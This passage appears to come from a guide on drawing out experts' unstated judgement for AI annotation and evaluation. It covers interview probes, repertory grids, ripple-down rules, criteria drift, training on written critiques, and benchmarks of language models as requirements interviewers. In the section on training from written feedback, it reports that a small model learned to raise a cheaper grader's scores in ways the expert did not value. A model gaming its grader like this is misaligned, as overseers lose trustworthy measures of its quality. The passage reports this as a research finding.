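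The team also tried to measure whether different students had found the same things, but gave up because nobody could reliably tell whether one student's "look of the smoke" was the same item as another's "color and movement of smoke". A developer who interviews several raters will face the same difficulty, which is a reason to write each rule from the start as a condition and a choice ("if the question shows X, prefer the answer that does Y").

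### Comparing the methods

Militello and colleagues complain that people have judged many of these methods only by whether they seemed to work on a particular project. They name Robert Hoffman's comparisons among the exceptions. Hoffman measured a method's efficiency as the number of informative statements it yielded per minute of total work, which included preparation, time with the expert, and analysis. In his study of aerial photo interpreters, unstructured interviews did poorly on this measure, and special tasks, such as working with restricted information, did better. Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues later reviewed methods from several research traditions, including human factors and expert systems, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*.

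The measure is useful for planning but does little to show whether the statements are right. Ten obvious remarks about tone would score higher than one rule that changes which answer a rater prefers. Hoffman's result also seems at odds with the ACTA study, where unstructured interviews did about as well as structured ones. The two are not directly comparable, because Hoffman counted statements per minute, while the students in the ACTA study all had the same amount of time and were judged on what they produced.

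Another way to evaluate an interview is to teach its findings to other people. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants in total. They reported the benefit of the training as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

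| Outcome, compared with conventional training | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the procedure | 1.36 | 0.67 to 2.05 |
| Technical performance, surgical trainees | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.96 |
| Technical performance, with a study of medical students added | 1.58 | 0.31 to 2.85 |

These are very large effects, but each of the first two comes from only four trials, and the studies had 27 participants on average. Four of the 12 studies enrolled only medical students. Two of those four compared the students' technical performance with that of conventionally trained students, and neither found a significant difference. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners may need some surgical experience before they can use what experts tell them about decisions.

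The trials also compared whole courses, so some of the benefit could have come from better organisation, if the new courses had it, rather than from the content the interviews supplied. Only seven of the 12 studies reported how the researchers interviewed the experts, so the review can't show which kind of interview works best. It does support using structured interviews with several experts, since all seven did so, and it gives a developer good reason to think these interviews will produce something worth teaching.

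For most annotation projects, the simulation interview is probably the best starting point, because it is cheap and every rater can respond to the same pairs. Think-aloud sessions are worth adding when the developer suspects that raters skim or stop early. The critical decision method suits experts whose hard cases happened outside the annotation project, such as a pharmacist who learned which questions to worry about while working at the counter.

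### One rating the guideline doesn't explain

Suppose the pharmacy raters' guideline tells them to prefer the answer that is accurate and responds directly to the question. Someone writes that she has a headache, has taken ibuprofen most days this month and wants to know what else she could try. Both answers ask about other medicines. The first then recommends paracetamol and gives the correct dose. The second says that taking painkillers this often can cause headaches, and advises her to talk to a doctor or pharmacist before trying another one. The guideline favours the first answer, but an experienced rater chose the second.

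The interviewer shows her the pair on the day she rated it, without telling her that her choice was unexpected. The table gives an invented interview that combines critical decision probes with simulation interview probes.

| Probe | What the rater reports |
|---|---|
| Take me through this one from the beginning. | She read the question, went back to "most days this month", and then looked to see which answer had picked that up. |
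| What did you think was going on? | The tablets might be causing the headaches. |
| What did you want an answer to do? | Deal with that before offering her anything else to take. |
| What was there to be said for the other answer? | It was clearer, and she would normally have chosen it. |
| What if she had taken ibuprofen once, last week? | She would choose the first answer. |
| What if the second answer still sent her to a doctor but didn't mention how often she takes ibuprofen? | She wouldn't prefer it, because it would just be passing her on to someone else. |
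| What would a new rater choose? | Probably the first, because it does what the guideline asks. |
| How often do you see a question like this? | A few times a week. |

The two "what if" questions do much of the work. Without them, the interviewer could have written down "prefer answers that refer people to a doctor", which fits the original rating equally well. With them, the candidate rule becomes: *if the question shows that the person is taking painkillers on most days, prefer the answer that addresses this before suggesting another painkiller.*

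The interviewer should record the case beside the rule, along with anything still unclear, such as how many days count as "most" or whether the rater would apply the rule to sleeping tablets. Her replies to the "what if" questions are only predictions of what she would choose. To check them, the developer can write the altered answers, mix them in with her ordinary work a week or two later and see which ones she chooses.

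### How these interviews go wrong

The easiest mistake is to suggest the answer in the question. A rater who is asked "Did you choose this one because it was safer?" will probably agree, since safety is a respectable reason and the interviewer seems to expect it. An open question such as "What did you notice?" is better.

Some published probes lead the expert too. In one from the ACTA knowledge audit, the interviewer says that experts detect cues and patterns that novices can't see, then asks for an example. In Hoffman's version, the interviewer tells the expert that her unusual judgments have probably become more accurate with experience, then asks her to remember one. An expert would find it awkward to reply that she had no example. The interviewer can drop the compliment and ask whether she has had such an experience, making clear that "no" is a useful answer.

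Experts may also offer a tidy principle because they want to help. Klein and MacGregor's list includes a question about what rule the officer was following when he chose an option, although by their own theory he may not have chosen between options at all. Their list also has a useful question to pair with it, about how conscious he was of making a decision. If a rater says she just knew, the interviewer should write that down and return to what was on the screen rather than keep pressing her for a principle.

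As a further check, suggested by Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the interviewer can show the pair and the rater's choice to someone who has never done the job and ask them to guess the reason. If the guess matches the rater's explanation, she may still be right, but her explanation adds little to what anyone would have assumed. An explanation that an outsider would not have guessed, such as the one about daily ibuprofen, is more informative if it also predicts her later ratings.

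Unusual cases can also lead to rules that are too broad. The *Critical Decision Method* page on Gary Klein's website says the method looks for "non-routine events", and experience shows most clearly in such cases. But a rater who once saw a dangerous answer about a child's dose may describe it vividly, and the developer may then write a rule that makes the model question every parent at length. Klein and MacGregor asked officers whether an incident fitted a standard scenario and how many like it they had attended. Answers to such questions are rough estimates, so the interviewer should also go through about ten randomly chosen ratings. If the rule isn't relevant to any of them, it may still be correct, but it needs a narrow condition before anyone adds it to the guideline.

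## Drawing out rules through comparisons and corrections

In the interview about daily ibuprofen, the questions that narrowed down the rule asked the rater to compare her chosen answer with a slightly different one. This is easier than stating a general rule, because she only has to look at two answers and say how they differ, rather than recall hundreds of ratings and find what they share. Correcting a wrong answer helps in a similar way, because the mistake shows her which part of her standard the answer fails to meet. Kang, Preston and Compton note in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that experts are usually good at judging cases but not at stating their knowledge in abstract form.

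### Repertory grids

The American psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s. He thought people make sense of the world through contrasts, such as friendly and hostile, and that each person has her own set. His patients used the grid to compare people in their lives, and builders of expert systems later had specialists use it to compare cases from their work.

Suppose a pharmacy rater has six answers to people with headaches, labelled A to F. The interviewer shows her A, B and C and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. She says that A and B ask what else the person takes, while C names a tablet straight away. The interviewer turns this into a five-point scale, with "asks about other medicines" at 1 and "names a remedy at once" at 5. Comparing other sets of three, she says that D and F are careless but E is careful, B and C are brief but E is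 long, and C and E sound warm but A sounds cold. When she stops finding new contrasts, she rates all six answers on every scale.

| Scale (1 to 5) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about other medicines – names a remedy at once | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Careful – careless | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Brief – long | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Warm – cold | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

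Some of these scales may be different names for the same distinction. To find out, the interviewer compares the rows. If the rater gives answer *i* a rating of *aᵢ* on one scale and *bᵢ* on another, a simple measure of how well the scales match across *n* answers is

$$\text{match} = 100\% \times \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|}{4n}\right)$$

Two rows match 100% if they are identical and 0% if they are as far apart as possible. Two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, which makes the largest possible difference between rows 24 points. The top two rows differ by one point on D and one on E, or 2 points out of 24, so they match 92%. When this rater calls one of these answers careful, she seems to mean that it asks about other medicines. That is more useful to a guideline writer than "answers should be careful".

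Two scales can also match in reverse. The "asks" and "brief" rows match only 38%, but reversing the "brief" row (replacing each rating *r* with 6 − *r*) raises the match to 79%. The answers that ask about other medicines are mostly the long ones, so length could be a visible correlate. Answer B is short, but it asks the question and still gets a 2 for carefulness. More answers like B, along with some long ones that don't ask, would show whether length matters to her. Warmth matches no other scale by more than 63% in either direction. A 63% match means little, since random ratings spread evenly over five points would match 60% on average.

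Six answers are too few to be conclusive, and two scales may match only because the interviewer picked answers where both features occur together. The grid also records how the rater describes answers, which may not be how she chooses between them. Adding her overall verdicts as another row gives a first idea of which scales matter to her. Algorithms that extract principles from preference pairs search for similar patterns across many more choices.

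### Laddering

"Asks about other medicines" describes what an answer does but not why the rater wants it. Dennis Hinkle, a student of Kelly's, developed laddering in the 1960s to find the reason behind a contrast. The interviewer asks which end of the scale the rater prefers and why, then asks why that reason matters. To get back to specifics, the interviewer asks how the rater would recognise an answer that met the concern.

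| Question | Rater's reply |
|---|---|
| Which kind of answer do you prefer? | One that asks what else the person takes. |
| Why does that matter? | She might already be taking paracetamol without knowing it. |
| How could that happen? | A lot of cold and flu remedies contain it, and people don't think of those as medicines. |
| Why is it a problem if she takes both? | Too much paracetamol can damage her liver. |
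| How would you know that an answer had dealt with this? | It would mention cold and flu remedies by name. |

The last reply is more specific than the rule she started with, and it changes which answers should pass. "Are you taking any other medication?" satisfies the original rule but may not reveal the cold remedy. Another answer could instead warn against combining paracetamol with cold remedies, without asking anything. The developer can write both answers and ask her to rate them. If she rates the warning as highly as the question, the rule is really about preventing a double dose.

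A ladder consists largely of "why" questions, which Ericsson and Simon thought people often answer by inference. Most ladders in this field will also end at "safety", which would justify almost any rule about medicines. The interviewer should therefore stop asking "why" once the replies no longer help to choose between two answers.

### Ripple-down rules

Grids and ladders take experts away from their ordinary work. In the 1980s Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney worked out how to collect rules during it. They were maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners. As Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, recounts, they concluded that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion. Experts justify why it is right, and the justification depends on the context. Compton's method, ripple-down rules,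 asks only for a justification of this kind:

1. The program gives a conclusion about a case. At the start it has only a default conclusion.
2. If the expert agrees, nothing changes. If she disagrees, she gives the right conclusion.
3. She names a feature that distinguishes this case from the stored case that prompted the old rule, known as its *cornerstone case*.
4. The program checks that the stored case doesn't also fit the new condition. It then adds the new rule as an exception to the old one and stores the present case with it.

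The next table applies this to the pharmacy answers, with "send back" as the default.

| Case | Program's conclusion | Expert's correction | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The person has a one-off headache. The answer asks about other medicines, then recommends paracetamol. | Send back (default) | Approve: it asks about other medicines | Rule 1: if the answer asks about other medicines, approve |
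| 2. The person has taken ibuprofen most days this month. The answer is the same. | Approve (rule 1) | Send back: she takes painkillers on most days | Rule 2, an exception to rule 1: if the person takes painkillers on most days, send back |
| 3. The person is the same as in case 2. The answer asks about other medicines and deals with the frequent painkillers before suggesting anything. | Send back (rule 2) | Approve: it deals with the frequent use first | Rule 3, an exception to rule 2: if the answer deals with frequent use first, approve |

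Suppose the expert had said "it recommends another painkiller" in case 2. Case 1 also has that feature, so the program would have rejected it and she would have had to find another. To judge a new answer, the program starts at the default, follows the exceptions that fit and gives the conclusion of the last one. After three corrections, it has much the same rule about frequent painkillers as the interview produced, though the expert never had to state the whole rule.

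Nobody edits or deletes an old rule, so an exception can change the conclusion only for cases that the old rule already covered. This limits the damage from a badly chosen feature but doesn't prevent it. Rule 2 could overturn a correct approval, and the program would not detect the error if that case had never prompted a rule, because it stores only cases that did. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that the check "is not total validation".

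A later version of the method allows several conclusions about one case, so an answer can be labelled both unsafe and too long. A new rule must then exclude every stored case that would wrongly reach its conclusion. The program shows the expert these cases one at a time, and when she chooses features to exclude one, it also drops any others those features exclude. Compton and colleagues say the rule is usually precise enough after she has seen two or three cases. They also point out that methods based on Kelly's psychology share this focus on distinguishing between cases.

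In a repertory grid, the interviewer picks the cases beforehand, so the method misses any distinction that those cases don't illustrate. Ripple-down rules use whatever cases turn up, but the expert can choose only from features that the program records. Recording features is simple enough for blood tests, but for text, someone has to define a feature such as "deals with the frequent use first" and decide whether each answer has it. An LLM could make that decision, but any mistakes it made would carry over into the rules.

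### How the method did in a pathology laboratory

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, was the first ripple-down rules system in routine use. From 1991 to 1995 it wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, and a pathologist checked them. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a history of such systems, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. It eventually had about 2,000 rules. A pathology registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, wrote about 200 of them before the launch. Kang and colleagues report that an expert with no programming skills added all the rules and the project needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it.

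The history gives no accuracy rate for PEIRS, and the number of rules can't be used to estimate one. PEIRS gained about 1,800 rules in four years, slightly more than one a day, but some of these would have supplied a missing comment rather than corrected a wrong one, and a pathologist could also have fixed a comment without adding a rule. PEIRS is good evidence that a specialist can build a large set of rules by correcting cases, but weaker evidence that the rules were right.

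Kang and colleagues measured accuracy in a simulation, replacing the human expert with a program that had learned its own rules from one of three data sets, covering chess endgames, noughts and crosses, and thyroid tests. This simulated expert corrected the system's mistakes on up to three quarters of the cases, and the researchers tested the result on the rest. The error rates were comparable to those of rules that a machine-learning program had derived directly from the data, except when the simulated expert chose distinguishing features at random. So the method depends on the expert knowing which differences matter, not just on accumulating exceptions. The error rates may be too low, however, because the simulated expert had learned from the whole data set, including the test cases.

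A project at IBM bears more directly on whether a method has learned a rule or only its visible correlates. Researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on new addresses from the same area as the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from across India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should be, while the other methods had learned statistical patterns. That is plausible, but the IBM team had also written some rules without reference to cases and supplied its system with dictionaries, so the corrections may not fully explain the result.

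The method has remained in commercial use. Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company founded by people who had worked on PEIRS, sells it to laboratories, where a pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add a rule. One rule set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and 10 hours or less in each later year. These figures come from people close to the product, and Compton holds a small stake in the company, as disclosed in the history.

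Somebody still has to notice the mistakes before they can be corrected. Compton and colleagues had the program warn when a case contained a value it had not seen before under the same sequence of rules. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the program warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many but not all errors. A similar warning could flag answers for an expert to check in the pharmacy developer's system, but the developer could not safely ignore the rest.

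### Criteria that change during grading

Compton's method assumes that nobody can write down all the criteria beforehand. Developers who evaluate language models often try to write them first and grade afterwards. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) studied users of EvalGen, a tool they built to help people write criteria and turn them into automatic checks. The users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them define their criteria. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so that person could not have listed them in advance.

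A rater's criteria can seem to drift when she finds a gap in them or when she changes her standard. Suppose the fortieth answer asks about eleven medicines by name, and she marks it down because nobody would read such a list. No earlier answer had done this, so she has found a gap in her criteria without changing her mind about anything. But if she approves a dozen answers that don't mention cold remedies and then starts rejecting answers for leaving them out, her standard has changed and her earlier ratings no longer reflect it.

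The developer can tell these apart by searching the earlier answers for the feature she has just objected to. If any have it, she should rate those again. It also helps to note when each criterion was added to the list, and to collect the ratings for a final test only after the list has stopped growing.

Criteria that people set before seeing any outputs are therefore likely to be incomplete, but letting the criteria change in response to outputs has risks too. A rater who reads hundreds of long-winded answers may get used to them and stop marking them down. Criteria based on one model's mistakes may also miss those of the next model, or of the same model after more training.

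### Training from written feedback

A developer can train a model directly on an expert's corrections instead of turning them into rules. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* for tasks where an expert can judge the work well but has time to judge only a little of it.

In the experiments, a stronger language model gave feedback in place of a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and then gave a score out of 100. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI alignment experiments.

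During training, a cheaper grader based on the small model scored most of the outputs. Over time, the small model learned to get high scores from this grader in ways that the stand-in expert did not value, and the expert's scores began to fall. The researchers therefore collected new critiques and updated the grader during training, either when the expert's scores fell or at fixed intervals, depending on the version.

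They first trained each small model directly on the stand-in expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured success by the share of that gain achieved by each method that needed fewer judgments.

| How the cheaper grader learned the standard | Stories: share of the gain | Plans: share of the gain |
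|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics based on ten graded examples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From training on the written critiques and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubrics helped with stories, but for plans they did no better than the original instructions. Writing new rubrics after the first round added little in either task. Ten examples were enough to write a rubric, but the story experiment still used about 3,000 expert judgments, mostly to choose between rubrics and to check whether the expert's scores had begun to fall. The small grader may have been unable to apply a good rubric, so the result doesn't show that the standard was impossible to write down.

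The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. A story grader that learned from critiques without scores did as well as one that learned from both. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on scores alone, the expert's scores started falling within 200 training steps after every update, even though this grader had as many examples as the most successful one. But the score-only grader gave a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which may explain some of their advantage.

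Feedback on later stories also seemed to help. When the researchers restarted the story training from the beginning, graders that had learned from later stories recovered the full gain, but the grader that had seen only stories from before training did not. This fits the worry that criteria based on early outputs miss later faults, although the later graders had also seen more examples. Outputs on which the cheaper grader was unsure of its score, or disagreed with the expert, were not clearly more useful than random ones for writing the grader's prompts.

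A human expert's critiques would probably be less useful than the stand-in's. The stand-in wrote its assessment before choosing a score, so the two are likely to be closely connected, whereas a person may decide at a glance and find reasons afterwards. The stand-in's instructions for judging stories also told it to dislike clichés and open philosophising, and the cheaper grader began with the same instructions, so part of the stand-in's taste was explicit from the start. With a pharmacist, the unstated rules would matter most.

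The time needed to write critiques is another obstacle. Even the smallest training set began with 3,000 of them, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. Its "100%" means that a model scored as well with the stand-in as a model trained directly on the stand-in's scores. A developer could try a smaller version with the pharmacy raters by training one grader on their choices alone and another on their choices and comments, then checking which better predicts choices that neither has seen. For a fair comparison, both graders should write an assessment before choosing.

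## Asking clients about needs they take for granted

A client who commissions software may have only an idea of what she wants, whereas an expert who corrects an answer at least has the answer in front of her. The requirements analyst who interviews the client usually comes from outside her field. The client leaves out what all her colleagues know, because nobody she normally talks to needs to be told, and the analyst doesn't know enough to ask. A developer who writes guidelines for pharmacy raters is in much the same position as the analyst.

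### Misunderstandings as clues

A client's puzzling remark can lead an analyst to something the client has left out. Ferrari and colleagues, who interviewed the art historian with the paper archives, held 34 practice interviews with 18 people acting as customers. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and literature, and seven were software engineers. They talked freely about their ideas for new software. The same researcher played the analyst every time, and the team collected 232 ambiguous remarks, which he had either misunderstood or couldn't make sense of.

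One customer wanted an app that would tell him how long he had to wait for a bus. He then said it should also show where the bus was. The analyst asked why, since the app would already give the waiting time. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because if it was stuck he could travel another way. He needed help deciding whether to wait, and the analyst would have missed this if he had only written down "show the bus on a map".

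Ferrari and colleagues divide ambiguity into four kinds:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclarity | The analyst finds no meaning in the remark, or none that fits what he knows so far | The position of the bus |
| Multiple understanding | Two or more meanings seem possible, and he doesn't know which is right | A customer wants to see what is happening in "specific areas", which could be places or topics |
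| Incorrect disambiguation | He settles on one meaning, and it is wrong | A mother wants a baby swing whose movement "can change". He thinks of its speed, but she means its direction |
| Correct disambiguation | Several meanings are possible, but only the right one seems plausible to him | Someone goes to "the bank" to open an account |

The researchers never observed a correct disambiguation, because the conversation carries on and nobody notices that there was a choice of meanings. With domain experts, the analyst couldn't interpret 30% of the ambiguous remarks, often because of specialist terms, and another 21% didn't fit his understanding of the field. With software engineers, he couldn't interpret 24%, and another 24% had several plausible meanings. Misreadings discovered only later in the conversation made up 7% of the cases with domain experts and 1% with engineers. These last figures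 are probably too low, because they leave out misreadings that were never discovered.

The researchers judged that clearing up the ambiguity revealed something new in 96% of cases with domain experts and 91% with engineers. The new information from domain experts was mostly background knowledge about their field. But the interviews "were not meant to be a rigorous empirical study", and Ferrari and colleagues advise readers not to generalize from the percentages. The same people held the interviews, invented the categories and sorted the remarks into them. The high percentages are also unsurprising, because an analyst who asks about something he doesn't understand will nearly always learn something. The study doesn't show how much he would have learned by spending the time on other questions.

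In one example, a customer designing a recycling app mentioned in passing that users wouldn't get a fine for a certain mistake. The analyst had never heard of recycling fines, so he asked and learned that the customer's town fines residents who sort their rubbish badly. An analyst from the same town would not have found the remark odd, and one who knew nothing about recycling might have let it pass. This analyst noticed it because he already had expectations about how recycling works, which is another reason to read about a field before interviewing people in it.

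The most dangerous misunderstandings are those the listener sees no reason to question. Suppose a pharmacy rater says that a good answer "checks first". She means asking what other medicines the person takes, but the guideline writer thinks she means checking the facts, which fits everything else she has said. He can catch the mistake by repeating her point in his own words ("so it should get the dose right before anything else?"). Ferrari's analyst discovered some of his misreadings this way. He also noted ambiguous words while customers talked and asked about them afterwards. Neither habit helps if the client never says anything related to the missing knowledge.

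### What watching found that asking did not

An analyst can sometimes observe needs that a client never mentions. Sporsem and colleagues studied ship surveyors at DNV by watching them work for more than 80 hours and holding nine interviews, three with surveyors and six with developers and managers.

Within minutes of boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for use around explosive gases, and he went on to find numerous other problems. When the researchers asked why he had started there, he spoke of experience and a "gut feeling". An interviewer in an office might have learned no more than that. The researchers had gone aboard with the surveyors, so they could list things the surveyors seemed to respond to, such as fresh paint, an untidy deck, the condition of the lights and signs of stress among the crew. The list is the researchers' interpretation, and nobody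 tested whether, for example, a tidier deck would have changed what a surveyor inspected.

Surveyors also spent much of their time dealing with the captain and crew, which they considered irrelevant to software. When they boarded, they had coffee with the captain and talked about the ship's history or people they both knew. A friendly crew would open hatches and stop maintenance work for them. The surveyor and captain then planned the day around drawings and checklists, often on the surveyor's laptop. The developers were designing for one person at a screen and didn't know that surveyors used the laptop to reach agreement with a captain.

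The app for reporting faults worked, but surveyors avoided it on board. They had only short, unpredictable breaks, for instance while the crew measured the gas in a tank, and the app needed too many taps to use in that time. They took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. DNV had tested its designs with surveyors over video calls, which didn't reproduce these working conditions.

The comparison favours watching because the researchers spent far more time watching than interviewing surveyors. Longer interviews about particular inspections might have uncovered some of the same things. Surveyors and managers largely agreed with the findings when the researchers presented them, but the study didn't measure whether the findings improved the software.

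A developer can similarly sit beside an annotator as she rates answers or, with her consent, record her screen. This shows steps that the rating form misses, because the form records only her final choice. She might open a database of drug interactions before rating some answers but not others, or message a colleague about certain questions, and the developer can ask why.

### Language models as interviewers

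Interviewing and watching both take skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried having language models do the interviews. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o interview students who had read a description of their role as either the owner of a hair salon or the manager of a ski resort. Over 33 interviews, the better of two prompts fully brought out about 61% of the requirements in the descriptions and partly brought out another 13%. That prompt was only three sentences long and told the model to "bombard" the client with questions. The other prompt, which was much longer and contained interviewing guidelines, led to fewer mistakes, such as forgetting to summarise, but uncovered fewer requirements. With either prompt, GPT-4o made about as many mistakes as students trained in interviewing.

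In one interview, a student wasn't sure how to answer the model's question about how a customer would make a booking. She asked for help, and the model described a booking process step by step. Some students liked this kind of help. But a client may accept a suggestion because it sounds reasonable, and the transcript will then make it look as if she had wanted it all along. The same could happen with a rater who is asked why she preferred an answer.

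A model can also work from existing interviews. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, built a tool called LENS to do this and tried it on 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. At its best setting, LENS found every requirement that speakers had stated, but 27% of the items it listed were not stated requirements. Most of these errors came from descriptions of manual work, which LENS treated as requests to automate it.

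LENS also proposed 104 "latent" requirements. Two experts at the company thought that on average 75% of them would save time, though they agreed only moderately about which ones. Sivakumar and colleagues use "latent" for any plausible opportunity that fits what people said and the tools they have, so a suggestion can be useful even if the speakers didn't already know about it or want it. A guideline writer could use such a tool to propose rules from raters' interviews, then test each rule with a pair of answers.

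### Interviewing a simulated client

Interviews with real people are slow to repeat for every new model, so Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the client with a language model in *ReqElicitGym*. They started from complete descriptions of 101 websites and wrote a short, vague request for each. The details they left out became 632 hidden requirements, roughly six per website, about how users interact with the site, what it contains or what it looks like.

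The model under test receives the vague request and asks up to 20 questions, one at a time. It can stop at any time. A second model judges whether each question is about a requirement that is still hidden. If it is, the simulated client reveals that requirement; otherwise, the client reveals none. The main score is the share of hidden requirements that the tested model uncovers. Another score rewards finding them early. A requirement found at question *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is one point at the first question and half a point at the third. This score is the total points divided by the highest possible total for an interview of that length.

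The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements, while Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8%. Most models stopped after four to eight questions. GPT-5.2 nearly always asked all 20 allowed questions but still found only 13%, so asking more questions wasn't enough. Reasoning before each question raised every model's score for finding requirements early, but didn't reliably increase the number they found. No model found more than about 1% of the style requirements. The models probably didn't raise the subject, since a question such as "Do you have any colours in mind?" is easy to write.

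Much of the same team then tried to give the interviewer knowledge like an experienced analyst's. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read other website descriptions and build a tree of topics that clients tend to care about (an ontology). For example, "interaction" includes "search", which includes details such as filters and sorting, each with a question to ask. The interviewer starts with the branches closest to the client's request, reorders the remaining topics after each answer and drops those the client rejects.

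| Interviewer, using GPT-5.1 | Hidden requirements found | Style requirements found |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's basic prompt | 13% | Under 1% |
| LLMREI's three-sentence prompt | 39% | 9% |
| Prompt that warns of common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| Ontology | 69% | 55% |

Adding three sentences of instruction tripled the basic score, so the low results on the original benchmark partly reflect how the researchers prompted the models. The ontology's advantage is harder to interpret because its top three branches, interaction, content and style, are also the benchmark's categories for hidden requirements. The researchers built the rest of the ontology from a separate part of the collection that supplied the test websites. The interviewer therefore didn't have the answers, but it did have information about what descriptions in this collection usually specify. Experienced analysts have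 a similar advantage, which shrinks with unfamiliar kinds of client. A list of topics from past annotation projects might remind an interviewer to ask pharmacy raters about tone or length, but it would be unlikely to include cold remedies.

### Results with newer models

Models released later in 2026 did better on other tests. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build AI agents for a simulated business user who gave details only when asked. Claude Opus 5 drew out 65% of the relevant requirements, Kimi K3 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 59%. People given the same tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 available as an assistant, drew out 83%. These figures aren't directly comparable with ReqElicitGym's because the tasks and simulated users differ, but they show that a strong model can still miss about a third of what a client would have told it if asked.

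Asking at all makes a large difference. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), researchers hid half the constraints in each of 40 recruitment requests. A clarifying interview with a simulated user raised recovery of the hidden constraints from 13.8% to 67.5%. The share of all constraints captured rose less, from 29% to 41%.

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested how much it matters when a user reveals what she wants. Four models recommended books to a simulated user whose requirements stayed the same while the way she revealed them varied.

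| How the user reveals her requirements | Average success |
|---|---|
| States them all at the start | 97.5% |
| States one, and gives the others only if asked | 75.6% |
| Never states at least one, but accepts or rejects books the model proposes | 28.3% |

When the user would have answered questions, the models failed mainly because they didn't ask any. GPT-6.1 Sol learned nothing further from the user in 40–49% of these conversations. Telling it that she might have unstated requirements, and that it should ask about them before recommending anything, raised its success rate by 59 points. With that instruction, every model succeeded at least 93% of the time. But one broad question naming every field could get all the answers, so the test doesn't show whether models can think of good questions in an unfamiliar subject.

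The user who never states a requirement is more like a rater who can judge an answer but can't explain her judgment. When the models failed with this user, it was usually because they recommended a book without first proposing it to see how she reacted. On a smaller set of tasks, models told to propose books first succeeded between 48% and 62% of the time. The success rate rose to between 71% and 83% when the models were told what her rejections and refusals to answer meant. A simple program solved every task in this set by listing the possible requirements and crossing off those that a rejected book had met.

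An interviewer can therefore learn a lot from verdicts alone if it tests the possibilities systematically. But the books differed in only four recorded fields, such as genre and language, while a pharmacy rater's rule may concern something nobody has thought to list. The user also applied her requirements without error, whereas people's verdicts can vary, as those of Lin's experts did when they re-scored proposals.

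### What a simulated client leaves out

In ReqElicitGym, every hidden requirement comes from a written description, so the simulated client can state each one perfectly as soon as it is asked. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model asks about these requirements. It doesn't test whether the model can help someone express a need she has never put into words, or notice that the reason she gives is wrong. A simulated client that keeps to its list also can't become convinced that it has a need the interviewer suggested, whereas the student with the booking process might have.

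Jin and colleagues compared the simulated client in *ReqElicitGym* with what they call real users. They replayed 15 interviews about a salon and 18 about a ski resort, and checked whether the simulated client revealed requirements at the same points. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the interview counts exactly match those in Korn and colleagues' study, so the "real users" were probably students working from written descriptions. If so, the comparison shows that the simulation behaves like someone with a brief, who is much easier to interview than an expert with twenty years of habits.

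Simulated clients can also be less forthcoming than real ones. Narasimhan and Narasimhan examined 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. Users gave 36% of their first requirements about genre, period or country without prompting, 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after a suggestion. A client that volunteers nothing may therefore make a model look worse than it would with a talkative person. The choice of simulated user can also affect results. When language models replaced a program with fixed rules in the role of the book readers, the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 7 to 10 points, but that of GPT-6.1 Sol, which asked fewer questions, changed by at most 1.2 points. Narasimhan and Narasimhan say they haven't checked their simulated user against people.

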